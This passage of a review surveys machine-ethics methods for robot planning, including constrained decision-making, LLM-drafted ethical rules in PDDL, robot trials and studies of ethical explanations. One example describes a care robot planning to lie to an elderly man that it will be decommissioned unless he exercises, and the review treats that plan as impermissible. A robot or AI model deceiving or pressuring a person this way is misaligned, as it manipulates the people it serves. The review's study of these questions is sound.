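With a theory that allows stealing if Hal's money covers the cost, he leaves the larger of two sums, and the figure is 0.147.

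The planner first finds all the policies that no other policy beats on one consideration while matching it on the rest, then compares them by hypothetical retrospection. It can also work towards an ordinary goal by discarding policies whose expected cost exceeds a budget. Without a budget, a program that manages a company's investments might keep giving to charity until the company went bankrupt.

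On a 2020 laptop, the tests took between 43.6 and 59.2 milliseconds. But the problem has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the search had to explore at least 243 of them. A policy can have exponentially many possible outcomes, so Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially. They recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

A robot with little computing time might also need to rely on different theories. *Accounting for Context* (2026) argues that a theory's weight should depend on the situation as well as on how much support the theory has. It also argues that theories based on consequences do badly when resources are limited. A firefighting robot can apply a duty such as "fight fires in rooms where someone is in immediate danger" without predicting how each fire will spread.

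### Morality as a limit on the robot's policy

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) separate the task from the ethics in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*. Their robot chooses the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy a moral principle. The reward covers only the task, so no amount of it can justify breaking the principle. They test simplified versions of three ethical theories in simulations of a self-driving car on three trips.

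| Theory | A policy is acceptable if | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | it has no chance of entering a forbidden state | 15–28% |
| Prima facie duties | the expected total penalty for neglected duties is within a tolerance | 7–24% |
| Virtue ethics | every action is one that a moral exemplar took in the same state | 21–94% |

The last column gives the "price of morality", the loss compared with a car that follows no ethical theory. The loss was largest when the exemplars avoided highways and places with many students, because the car then had to take a long detour.

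Sometimes no policy satisfies the principle. If the designer made every state in which someone dies forbidden, the method would return no policy for Hal, because waiting and stealing both risk a death. Hal would still have to do one or the other. Svegliato and colleagues recommend that developers in this situation reconsider the moral implications of the system and adjust it if this is safe. This advice is useful before the robot goes into service, but it doesn't help in an emergency. Hypothetical retrospection would still return a policy, the one least open to criticism.

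A ban on any chance of harm can also stop a robot from acting at all. The simulated car can obey such a ban because the forbidden states concern its own speed, which it controls. If the designer instead forbade every state in which the car injures a pedestrian, almost any trip would carry some risk of reaching one, and the car might never leave its parking space.

A tolerance avoids this, but the result depends on how large the designer makes it. Suppose each death in Hal's case carries a penalty of 10. The expected penalties are then 5 for stealing and 8.4 for waiting. Neither policy is acceptable with a tolerance of 4, and only stealing is acceptable with a tolerance of 6. With a tolerance of 9, both are acceptable, and the choice between them depends on the reward, which has nothing to do with ethics.

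Limits on expected penalties can also permit behavior that is sometimes extremely dangerous. A common method in safe reinforcement learning has the same drawback. In that method, the designer sets an upper bound on the expected total penalty, as *MoralityGym* (2026) explains. Suppose the limit is an average of one violation per trip. A car that speeds past pedestrians once on every trip meets this limit, and so does a car that speeds past them a hundred times on one trip in a hundred.

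Keeping the ethics separate from the reward function seems to make a designer's job easier. Svegliato and colleagues asked seven planning and robotics experts to enforce the same moral requirements in two ways. When the experts wrote them as duties with a tolerance, all the policies met the requirements and were otherwise optimal, and the work took 24 minutes on average. When they changed the reward function instead, the work took 45 minutes, and most of the policies either broke the requirements or were slower than necessary.

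Later papers extend this approach. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, adds principles that take a wider moral community into account. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Makarova and Abbas (2025), expresses the limit in deontic logic and improves the robot's policy step by step within it. This method reaches a policy that no small change can improve, but a very different policy might still be better.

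### When chance and other people combine

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides responsibility between agents when chance also affects the outcome. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. When braking, car 1 has a 20% chance of failing to stop and car 2 has a 60% chance. They crash if neither stops.

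| Who brakes? | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| both | 0.12 |
| only car 2 | 0.6 |
| only car 1 | 0.2 |
| neither | 1 |

Suppose neither car brakes. Car 1's choice not to brake adds 0.48 to the probability of a crash if car 2 brakes, and 0.8 if it doesn't. The average, 0.64, is car 1's share of the responsibility. The same calculation gives car 2 a share of 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that would exist even if both cars braked, so neither is responsible for it. This way of dividing a joint result is called the Shapley value.

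A car can then weigh its share of responsibility against its travel time. Mu and Najib show how to compute equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where neither car can do better by changing its own. Computing them takes only a polynomial amount of memory if the aim is to reach or avoid certain states.

Car 1 has the larger share of responsibility because its brakes work better, which gave it more power to prevent the crash. If its brakes were as unreliable as car 2's, its share would fall from 0.64 to 0.32. An owner could therefore lower a car's share by neglecting its maintenance, unless the designer includes maintenance in the model as an earlier choice.

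## Who writes the ethical rules, and can language models help?

All these methods need somebody to write the robot's values, duties or penalties in a formal language. That person usually starts from a general principle such as "respect privacy", but a planner can use only conditions on particular facts and actions. For example, what privacy requires of a robot that looks after a woman in her home changes during the day.

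| Situation | What the robot should do | What the action model must record |
|---|---|---|
| She is washing | stay out of the bathroom | where she is and whether she is washing |
| A neighbour is visiting | not mention her diagnosis | who can hear the robot |
| She has fallen in the bathroom | go in | whether she has fallen |

The designer has to think of each case and write a rule for it, and another household may need different rules. Nallur points out that a robot with rules fixed in advance will struggle in situations the designer didn't anticipate. The action model can also lack the vocabulary a rule needs. If it doesn't record who can hear the robot, nobody can write the rule about the neighbour, however well they understand privacy.

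### Drafting rules with a language model

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and write code. In *Principles2Plan*, Zhong and colleagues use one to draft the rules and leave the decisions to a person. The process has five steps:

1. The user uploads the PDDL domain and problem files, describes the initial state and any assumptions, and enters principles such as privacy or beneficence (doing good). The user also chooses a language model.
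2. The language model drafts rules in ordinary language. Each rule has one or more ethical features, and the model explains why it wrote the rule.
3. The user adds, deletes and edits rules, then gives each feature a significance level from 1 to 5.
4. The language model translates the rules into PDDL-Ethical, and the user checks the code with the rules alongside it.
5. A program converts the code into action costs for Fast Downward, and the user sees the new plan next to the one it finds without the rules.

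Suppose the woman in the bath needs a towel. Without ethical rules, the robot plans to fetch one and carry it in. The language model might draft the rule "entering an occupied bathroom is intrusive". If the user gives intrusiveness a high level, the robot could instead plan to hand the towel to the woman's daughter and ask her to take it in.

Showing both plans lets the user see what the rules changed. But if the plans are identical, the user can't tell from them whether the original plan was already acceptable or the code failed to apply a rule.

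Users need to understand planning and PDDL to check the code. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the system's intended users, such as experts in elderly care, are unlikely to have this knowledge. A nurse could therefore correct a bad rule in step 3 but miss a faulty translation of a good rule in step 4.

### What the test scores measure

Zhong and colleagues had already tested the underlying method with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model from early 2025 that is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. According to the research page *Machine Ethics*, the test covered nine scenarios in three domains. The drafted rules had an average similarity score of 0.82. Code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases "with minimal manual edits", so the success rate without edits was probably lower. Zhong and colleagues describe the results as promising but not exceptional.

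The similarity score comes from Sentence-BERT, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. A score near 1 means two texts are close in wording and topic, but they can still contradict each other. "The robot may tell the neighbour" and "the robot may not tell the neighbour" differ by one word, so they could score highly despite giving opposite instructions.

The success rate for code has a similar limitation, because code can run without expressing the rule it came from. Neither number measures whether the robot's plans became more ethical. To find that out, researchers would have to ask people to judge the plans, ideally without telling them which plans used the rules.

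### Translating a person's own rules

Users who already know what they want may need a language model only to translate their rules, not to suggest them. *An LLM-powered Collaborative Task Planning Framework* (Favier, La and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns ordinary sentences into PDDL3 constraints without showing the user any PDDL.

The translation has two stages. A language model first splits the sentence into simpler, more explicit constraints and explains its choices, and the user can correct them in ordinary language. The model then writes each constraint in PDDL3, and a separate program checks the syntax. To reduce the risk of bias, Favier and colleagues then use a different language model to translate the code back into ordinary language, so that the user can compare it with the original request.

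For example, a user might say, "Give her some privacy in the bathroom." The system could produce this constraint:

```
(always (not (and (in-bathroom robot)
                  (washing patient))))
```

In ordinary language, this constraint means that the robot is never in the bathroom while the patient is washing. The user may approve the constraint without thinking about falls. If the patient falls while washing, any plan to help her in the bathroom violates the constraint, and the planner reports no solution. The constraint needs a further condition, "and the patient has not fallen". Translating the code back into ordinary language helps the user find mistakes in what the rule contains, but it doesn't reveal a missing exception.

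The same omission would be less serious in Principles2Plan because its rules only add penalties, so the robot could still go in to help her. But it might also go in just to deliver a towel if no better plan exists.

Favier and colleagues simulate the finished plan on screen, which gives the user another chance to notice a problem. They also acknowledge that some constraints can't be encoded because the action model lacks the necessary facts. They demonstrate the system but don't measure how often its translations are correct.

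### How often are translations correct?

Language models are good at translating simple goals into PDDL. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, more than half of them written by people who had never used PDDL. Six models from 2025 translated 92–96% of the goals correctly.

Half of the 90 goals were impossible to express with the given action model, and the correct answer was to say so. Each language model still produced PDDL for two to four of these 45 goals. For ethical rules, this is a worse mistake than refusing to translate, because the planner accepts the code and the user gets no warning. An earlier version of the instructions caused many more such errors, which Balyo and colleagues reduced by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

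These goals describe only the final state, but many ethical rules apply throughout a plan. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested such rules in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* by adding one sentence to standard problems about stacking blocks and finding a coin in a house. For example, after moving the red block, the robot must immediately move the yellow one, which has the same form as the door rule.

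The extra sentence often halved the share of problems for which the system produced a correct plan. For Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the test, the share fell by around 30%. Performance dropped both when the models wrote plans directly and when they wrote formal code for a planner or solver.

PDDL3 did worse than ordinary PDDL, although it was designed for constraints. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less PDDL3 in training. PDDL3 constraints also can't express the rule about the red and yellow blocks unless the model adds a fact recording which block the robot has just moved. When the models could use error messages to revise their code up to three times, most of the remaining errors were errors of meaning that a syntax checker can't find, such as a missing fact.

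Huang and colleagues also had the models write linear temporal logic, but only for the coin problems, which have simple actions. The models wrote formulas for the house, the moves and the goal, then a separate formula for the extra rule. The program joined the formulas with "and", which can only add restrictions. If one formula keeps the robot out of the bathroom, adding "go in if she has fallen" creates a contradiction when she falls, so the model would have to rewrite the first formula to allow an exception.

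One way to prevent malformed formulas is to force the language model's output to follow the grammar of the logic, as in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025). But a grammatical formula can still express the wrong rule. For example, the door rule is grammatical with either strong or weak "next", but only the strong version stops a plan from ending with the door open.

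For this reason, some systems rely on experts. In *T3 Planner* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro translates instructions for a moving robot into signal temporal logic, and people familiar with formal methods check the syntax and meaning. By contrast, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of language-model agents to write the entire PDDL description, repair it and resolve ambiguities without human help. This is convenient for a delivery schedule, but if the ambiguous word is "privacy", the agents are making an ethical decision that nobody reviews.

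Small error rates also compound across rules. If a language model has a 95% chance of translating each rule correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that it translates all of a robot's 20 rules correctly is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

### Could a language model make the plan itself?

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, show that the usual argument for a separate planner, that language models can't plan reliably, is out of date. They wrote 360 new problems based on the latest planning competition and checked every answer with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 performed about as well as the classical planners.

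A language model can also write a program that solves a whole class of planning problems. *GenePlan* (2026) uses GPT-4o, a much older model, to improve such programs over many rounds. Each score compares the cost of the program's plan with that of a reference plan, and lower-cost plans score higher. The programs averaged 0.91 on 240 problems, while Fast Downward averaged 0.93 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

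Both results depend partly on meaningful names. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names in their problems with meaningless ones, the language models did worse, although Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive. Removing the names severely impaired GPT-4o's ability to write working programs. A name like "horn" suggests noise and annoyance, which may help a language model even if the designer left some of this out of the action model. Calling the action "signal-2" removes that hint. A classical planner, by contrast, searches the same states whatever the names are.

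A complete formal planner can also prove that no plan satisfies all the robot's values, which means the robot faces a moral conflict. If a language model finds no such plan, it may have missed one. Similarly, an optimal planner can prove that no other plan has a lower total penalty. These guarantees are often unavailable in practice, since even the best classical planner in Corrêa and colleagues' test left 126 problems unsolved.

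Checking and comparing finished plans is much easier than finding them. A robot could therefore collect candidates from both a language model and a classical planner, discard the invalid ones and rank the rest. In Huang and colleagues' tests, asking a language model directly for a plan worked better overall than asking it for formal code, so the model is a useful source of candidates. But ranking them still requires formal values that somebody has checked.

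### Whose values should the robot follow?

Even a perfect translation does not settle whose idea of privacy the robot should follow. In their survey of machine ethics, Zhong and colleagues report that researchers do not agree on which ethical theory is best or who should choose one.

Some researchers rely on experts. This works best in medicine, where professionals broadly accept four principles: respecting patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and treating people fairly. A biomedical ethicist trained an adviser program called MedEthEx by supplying the right answer to each of a set of cases, and the program worked out how to balance the duties. Nallur gives the example of a patient who refuses an antibiotic that could save their life. The program advises the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind, because they may not foresee the consequences of refusing. People who put more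 weight on autonomy might object, so relying on experts doesn't remove the disagreement. Many fields also lack a comparable set of principles.

Others ask the public. The Moral Machine, an online experiment in ten languages, collected more than 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Noothigattu and colleagues used such decisions to model individual preferences, then combined the models into a collective one, as a fallback for cases that principles don't settle.

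Delphi is a language model trained on large collections of people's judgements to answer everyday moral questions. Its answers often matched people's, but Talat and colleagues asked what would count as a representative sample of situations. They also argued that a record of what people think is right doesn't establish what is right, and that giving automatic answers to moral questions discourages people from debating them.

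These objections also apply to a language model that drafts rules. The word "privacy" doesn't determine what the robot should do when a daughter asks about her mother's diagnosis, so the model fills in the details from patterns in its training text. Zhong and colleagues note that most existing collections of moral judgements are in English and come from English speakers. If a model's training text has a similar bias, its draft may present one culture's expectations as the meaning of the principle, and the user can't correct this without noticing it.

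Hooker and Kim think a person, specifically the programmer, should continue to apply principles to particular situations. This makes the programmer clearly responsible, but a programmer may know little about nursing.

Zhong and colleagues argue that explicit principles should come first and that data should only supplement them or serve as a last resort. They compare this to a child learning basic values from parents before learning from experience. They want ethicists, computer scientists and experts in each field to write the principles together, with governments and large organisations involved. They also call for data from more languages and cultures.

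Principles2Plan largely fits this position, because a person supplies the principles and has the final say on the rules. However, that person is the system's user, who may be a researcher or a care expert. The woman in the bath has no part in the process, even though the user's significance levels can determine what happens to her. If intrusiveness is at level 4 and delay at level 2, the robot may wait for her daughter to come home and take the towel in, whereas it may walk in with the towel itself if the levels are reversed.

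On a matter like this, the woman's own wishes seem a better guide than an expert's estimate or a public vote, and an agent like the one from Olson and colleagues could take its norms from what she says. But her wishes can't settle rules that also affect other people, such as a rule on whether to warn a neighbour about an infection. Censi and colleagues' proposal to let regulators set the important priorities suits those rules better.

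Zhong and colleagues also question whether robots should follow the same standards as people. The woman might accept a nurse's help in the bath but object to a robot whose camera records it. A privacy rule written for nurses may not cover recordings.

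## What has been shown with robots and with people?

A robot can break a well-written rule if it fails to detect that the rule applies or fails to move in a way that complies. Proofs about planners usually assume that the robot does both correctly, so only experiments can show how often it fails. Most of these experiments use simulated robots. Trials on physical robots tend to be smaller, and few involve members of the public.

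### A simulated arm and a forbidden cell

Waldner and colleagues measured both kinds of failure with their simulated arm, which pushes a cube across a grid with a forbidden centre. There were eight tasks, one for each starting cell. Each version of the planner attempted every task 50 times, with the exact goal position varying within the cell.

The planner has a camera image and readings from the arm's own joints, but not the cube's coordinates. A neural network called a world model predicts the effects of actions, such as a push, and smaller programs called probes read the cube's position from each prediction. The probes' readings become the facts for a set of laws in defeasible deontic logic.

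The ban on the centre has an exception. At the start of a run, a sign next to the grid turns yellow, and the arm must take the cube to a yellow check-in cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the centre becomes legal. Otherwise, the sign turns red and the arm must stop.

The version that discards illegal pushes obeyed the law in 64.7% of runs and reached the goal in only 66.2%, compared with 99.8% for the version with no law. It failed more often mainly because of the red sign. A violation usually stops the arm for good, so in this experiment a more obedient planner is also more successful.

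The exception worked as intended. When the planner could move the cube into the centre, it did so 7.4% of the time if the sign prohibited it and 53.5% of the time if the sign permitted it.

In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a law in the middle of each run. At the third step the sign turned white, and a new rule required the cube to return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre then in 152 of the 400 runs. In 112 of those, it had entered legally under a green sign, so the change in the law alone caused the breach. A contrary-to-duty rule then obliged the arm to move the cube to the nearest legal cell, and the arm did so by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. The cube eventually returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs.

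### From the world to the facts

Waldner and colleagues gave the same planner the cube's true position to find out how much of the disobedience came from perception errors. It then obeyed in 93% of runs, so these errors account for about 28 percentage points. They call this problem the grounding gap, because the planner's inferences are valid but based on false information.

The prediction errors are large compared with the room available. The cube is 9 cm wide and each cell is 13.3 cm wide, so a cube in the exact middle of a cell has just over 2 cm to spare on each side. The predicted position was wrong by 3.1 cm on average, and by 19 cm or more in one push out of a hundred.

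False facts can also lead a robot to conclude that it has a duty. The law-abiding version concluded 129 times that it had to take the cube out of the centre, but in 68 of these cases the cube wasn't there. An obedience score doesn't count these mistakes, because the arm broke no law. In practice, however, a hospital robot that wrongly concluded it had entered a closed ward might abandon its delivery to report the breach to a nurse.

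The safety margin, which treats the cube as 4 cm larger on every side, raised obedience to 88.7% and also let more runs reach the goal. But a margin of this size cannot make up for a 19 cm error, and Waldner and colleagues left the choice of the best margin to future work.

The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per verdict, compared with 12.5 seconds to plan each push. The program also logs every verdict with the rule and the facts behind it. Comparing the log with the cube's true position shows whether bad perception caused a violation.

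### From the verdict to the motion

The other gap is between a legal conclusion and the constraint on the arm's movement. To turn "The cube must not be in the centre cell" into a constraint, an engineer has to decide whether it applies to the whole cube or only to its midpoint, and whether it applies during a push or only when the cube is at rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under all four readings.

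| Reading of the rule | No law | Penalty for violations | Discards illegal pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No part of the cube may enter the centre at any time | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
| No part may be in the centre when the cube is at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| The midpoint may not enter the centre at any time | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| The midpoint may not be in the centre at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |

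(The first row covers only this one rule, so its 65.5% differs slightly from the 64.7% for the whole set of laws.)

The law-abiding planner looks either unreliable or nearly perfect, depending on the reading. The three versions rank in the same order in every row, so the conclusion that the law changes behaviour holds on every reading. The size of the effect varies, with the law-abiding planner obeying between 2.8 and 6.9 times as often as the one with no law.

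The first two rows also show that in 17.8% of runs, the cube never touched the centre at rest but crossed part of it during a push, when the planner wasn't checking its position. To fix this fault, the planner would have to check the whole path of each push rather than follow a stricter law.

These scores come from rescoring earlier runs. A planner built to enforce a looser reading would probably use the extra freedom, for example by letting the cube's edge cut across the corner of the centre, and might then score below 97.8% even by the looser standard.

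A hospital rule such as "stay out of the ward at night" would raise the same question. Its wording doesn't settle whether a robot breaks it by stopping in the doorway and reaching in to hand over a blanket. Waldner and colleagues suggest that whoever drafts a rule should publish it with the measurable definition they had in mind, so that others can check the engineer's choice.

All of this took place in a simplified simulation. The cube couldn't rotate, and the sign changed colour according to the cube's true position, not the position the probes reported. Waldner and colleagues expect a further gap when moving to a physical arm.

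### Testing the rules without the cameras

If a robot has the right facts, applying the rules to them is much easier. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. Each rule has the form "if, then, unless". One of them tells the robot to show the next exercise after a minute's rest, with three exceptions:

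- If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, encourage them.
- If the robot has already encouraged them, ask on its screen how they are and what they want.
- If the exercise has caused a physical problem, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

When several exceptions apply, the last one takes precedence. A separate program monitors the conditions and sends the robot the required response. In 750 tests with random conditions, it selected the correct response every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average, including less than two milliseconds to evaluate the rules.

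The tests ran on a small wheeled robot, but a program supplied invented conditions instead of sensor readings and simulated the robot's actions. The perfect score therefore doesn't account for the grounding gap between the formal conditions and actions and what a robot actually senses and does. De Sanctis and colleagues also built a proof of concept on a real robot.

The correct answers came from the rules, so the score can't reveal a bad rule either. The robot is designed to consider physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient, so someone who gets hurt while doing every repetition wouldn't trigger the alert. De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary programming, which has to catch them before the rule applies.

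Four experts reviewed the rules in interviews and suggested changes, including a new rule for patients who complain during exercise. They disagreed about why the robot should refuse to share a patient's data without consent. Two thought refusing protects the patient's autonomy, and another thought it merely follows the law. All four were academics who had published on such rules. The interviews included no patients or nurses, who might have noticed different problems.

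### Refusing a command because of what it requires

A robot can receive an order that sounds harmless but can't be carried out without breaking a rule. *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* (Jackson, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with DIARC, a software architecture that connects a robot's language understanding to its goals and actions. DIARC could already refuse an action that was itself forbidden, and the paper adds a planner that looks ahead to check whether carrying out an order would require breaking a rule.

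In their example, a person tells the robot to report who is in a room. To do this, it has to make a noise so that people look up, take a picture, and then make its report. Nothing is wrong with reporting, but taking a picture in a washroom violates people's privacy. The rule is a PDDL3 constraint:

```
(always (or (not (did-takepicture))
            (not (in washroom))))
```

The robot recognises its location from laser scans. In a corridor, a laboratory and a study room, the planner returned the three-step plan. In the washroom, it found no plan and returned an "unsatisfiable core", a minimal set of requirements that can't all hold together. The core showed that taking a picture conflicted with being in the washroom.

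A robot could use this to explain its refusal, though Jackson and colleagues left the spoken refusal to future work. An explanation would be valuable because, according to earlier experiments they cite, a robot that responds unclearly to an immoral command can weaken people's own sense of the norm.

The test used real scans of four places rather than simulated ones. However, Jackson and colleagues recorded the scans in advance and played them back, to avoid gatherings of students during the COVID-19 pandemic. The robot carried out none of the plans.

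The constraint is also broader than the norm it represents. None of the three actions makes "did-takepicture" false again, so a robot that took a picture in the corridor couldn't enter the washroom later in the same plan, even with its camera off. None of the plans in the test involved moving between rooms, so the problem didn't arise.

### Robots that track what people know

Epistemic planning has run on physical robots, though for simple tasks. In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) used the humanoid robot Pepper and two external cameras to reproduce a test that psychologists give to children. Two people stand behind a table with three coloured cubes and three boxes. One puts the red cube in box 1 and leaves the room. The other moves it to box 2. Someone then asks the robot where the first person believes the cube is, and the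 right answer is box 1.

The robot updates an epistemic model after every action, and the model treats anyone who didn't see the action like the visitor who didn't notice the private message. The same method handles beliefs about beliefs. In a harder version with three people, the robot correctly answered that one person wrongly believed another was mistaken about the cube.

Dissing and Bolander ran 25 experiments on the simpler test with 50 people who had never used the robot. The robot identified their false beliefs correctly every time. But in most of the experiments, a participant had to repeat at least one action that the robot had missed, usually because the cube moved too fast for the cameras to read its printed marker.

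The result of 25 out of 25 therefore measures only the robot's reasoning. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026), which concerns physical safety, recommends that researchers report outside intervention as a rescue and not as the robot's own success. By that standard, the robot needed rescuing in most of the experiments. In an office, nobody would repeat a movement for the robot, so its model of what people believe would be wrong from then on.

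The robot can also use its model to decide when to speak. When someone says they have come for a particular cube, the robot corrects them if they are wrong about where it is and stays quiet if they already know.

This robot tracked beliefs but didn't plan. Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, added a planner and had Pepper work with a person on two tasks. In the first, the robot and the person each look for their own cube among four closed boxes, and each can reach only two. The goal is for both to know where their own cubes are. The robot's plan is to look in its two boxes and announce the person's cube if it finds it. It doesn't mention other cubes, because that wouldn't help with the goal. Nobody had to program it to leave them out, since the planner treats speaking as an action like any other.

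In the second task, the robot and the person have to pass each other on a small grid without talking, and neither knows where the other is going. If the person does something the plan doesn't cover, the robot makes a new plan.

To keep planning manageable, the program merges possible worlds that are equivalent for everyone. Bolander and colleagues show the effect with two agents who take turns flipping a coin in secret. Merging keeps the number of worlds at two, while without it the number doubles with each flip and exceeds a million after twenty.

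The planner has limits that would matter in a hospital. It represents knowledge but not mistaken belief, so unlike the earlier system it can't represent the person who thinks the cube is still in box 1. Only one agent may act at a time, and lights on the robot signal when the person should move. Bolander and colleagues give detailed planning times but no success rate for the robot. *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind* (2024) reports that Shvo and colleagues also used epistemic planning on a Pepper robot, to let it act on its own initiative once it had inferred what a person wanted.

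These robots can keep track of who knows what, which a rule about secrets or consent would require, but none of them had to follow an ethical rule.

### Keeping a distance in an office

A more recent hardware trial concerns the social norm that robots shouldn't crowd people. In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) learned this norm from data instead of writing it by hand. They started with recordings of acceptable behaviour, in which people steered robots along pavements by remote control. They then altered the recordings to create bad examples, such as a robot crowding the people in front of it, and searched for a signal temporal logic formula that accepts the originals and rejects the altered copies.

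The resulting formula has 17 parts. One requires a clearance of at least 0.48 metres at all times, and another raises this to 0.6 metres unless at least three people are around. Nobody chose these numbers, although the researchers did choose which kinds of bad behaviour to create. The formula can't cover norms that none of the examples break.

In simulation, the formula worked well as a veto on two navigation programs that hadn't learned it. Over 1,839 episodes, collisions ended 38.1% of one program's trips without the veto and 18.5% with it. For the other program, the figure fell from 30.1% to 5.2%. Both reached their destinations about as often as without the veto. But when Nukapotula and colleagues applied the formula to recordings of 1,696 simulated contacts with people, it flagged only about half of them, and it also flagged 22% of recordings without any contact.

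They then simulated a robot on five missions in a factory with 9 to 15 people walking around. It hit someone once, when a dense group kept it from finding an acceptable new plan in time.

In the physical trial, a wheeled robot called Jackal searched for a backpack while avoiding people in an office with six regions. Over six complete runs, it came within the one-metre limit of someone 28 times and typically reacted within about a quarter of a second. When it needed a whole new plan, getting one from a language model usually took 18 seconds. The closest it came to anyone was 0.975 metres.

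However, a simple distance monitor detected these close approaches, not the learned formula. The trial shows that a robot can notice a problem, get a new plan and switch to it without stopping its software, but the evidence for the learned norm comes only from simulation. Distance is also only a rough measure of how comfortable people feel. Someone might feel uneasy with a robot a metre away, and nobody asked the people in the office how they felt.

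### Can people tell which principle a robot follows?

A nurse or a patient's family may want to know why a robot chose one plan over another. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that answers such questions. In an example based on the film *Robot & Frank*, a care robot is trying to get an elderly man, Frank, to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that it will be decommissioned if he doesn't stay healthy. If it plans to lie, a supervisor can ask why it doesn't beg instead. The program then adds begging to the planning problem as a requirement, finds a new plan, and tests both plans against an ethical principle that the supervisor picks. Under deontology, the program reports that the original plan is impermissible because lying is bad, and that the new one is permissible because begging is not.

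If a plan contains both a lie and a theft, either one is enough to make it impermissible under deontology. If the program's explanation mentioned only the lie, it would suggest that removing the lie would make the plan permissible, so the program can list both.

Krarup and colleagues (2022) tested whether people learn anything from such explanations. They recruited 300 people online and excluded those who finished suspiciously fast or slowly, which left 245 with an average age of 27. Each participant read the switch version of the trolley problem and then a robot's judgement based on one of three principles.

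| Principle | Is pulling the lever permissible? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | yes | pulling a lever is not bad in itself |
| Utilitarianism | yes | saving five lives is better than saving one |
| Do-no-harm | no | the man's action causes a death |

Half of the groups also read the robot's judgement about doing nothing, which made the explanation contrastive. Participants then read the footbridge case and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts: that pushing the man is ethical, that refraining is ethical, that both are, and that neither is. They were told to ignore their own moral views.

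The explanations clearly affected what people expected the robot to approve of. People who had read the deontological or do-no-harm explanation thought the robot less likely to approve of pushing, and more likely to approve of refraining, than people who had read the utilitarian one. The deontological and utilitarian robots both permitted pulling the lever, so people can't have relied only on the word "permissible" and must have used the reason in the explanation.

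The longer, contrastive explanations had somewhat larger effects than the shorter ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may fill in the missing half of a comparison themselves. Do-no-harm may be the exception, because readers can't tell from the shorter explanation that the robot would let five people die. People who read the longer version were more confident that the robot would approve of refraining, although this difference also fell just short of significance.

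The study had no group without an explanation, so it shows that different explanations led to different predictions, but not how much the explanations improved people's predictions. The sizes of the six groups add up to 242, not 245, and Krarup and colleagues don't explain the difference. No robot was present. A participant who correctly predicts that a robot would push the man may still not want that robot in their home.

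The task was also about as easy as it could be, because both cases involve one action and the same numbers of lives, and the utilitarian explanation is nearly a statement of the principle. Krarup and colleagues note that for principles with several conditions, such as double effect, or for long plans with complicated causal relations, people may need an explanation of the principle as well as the verdict.
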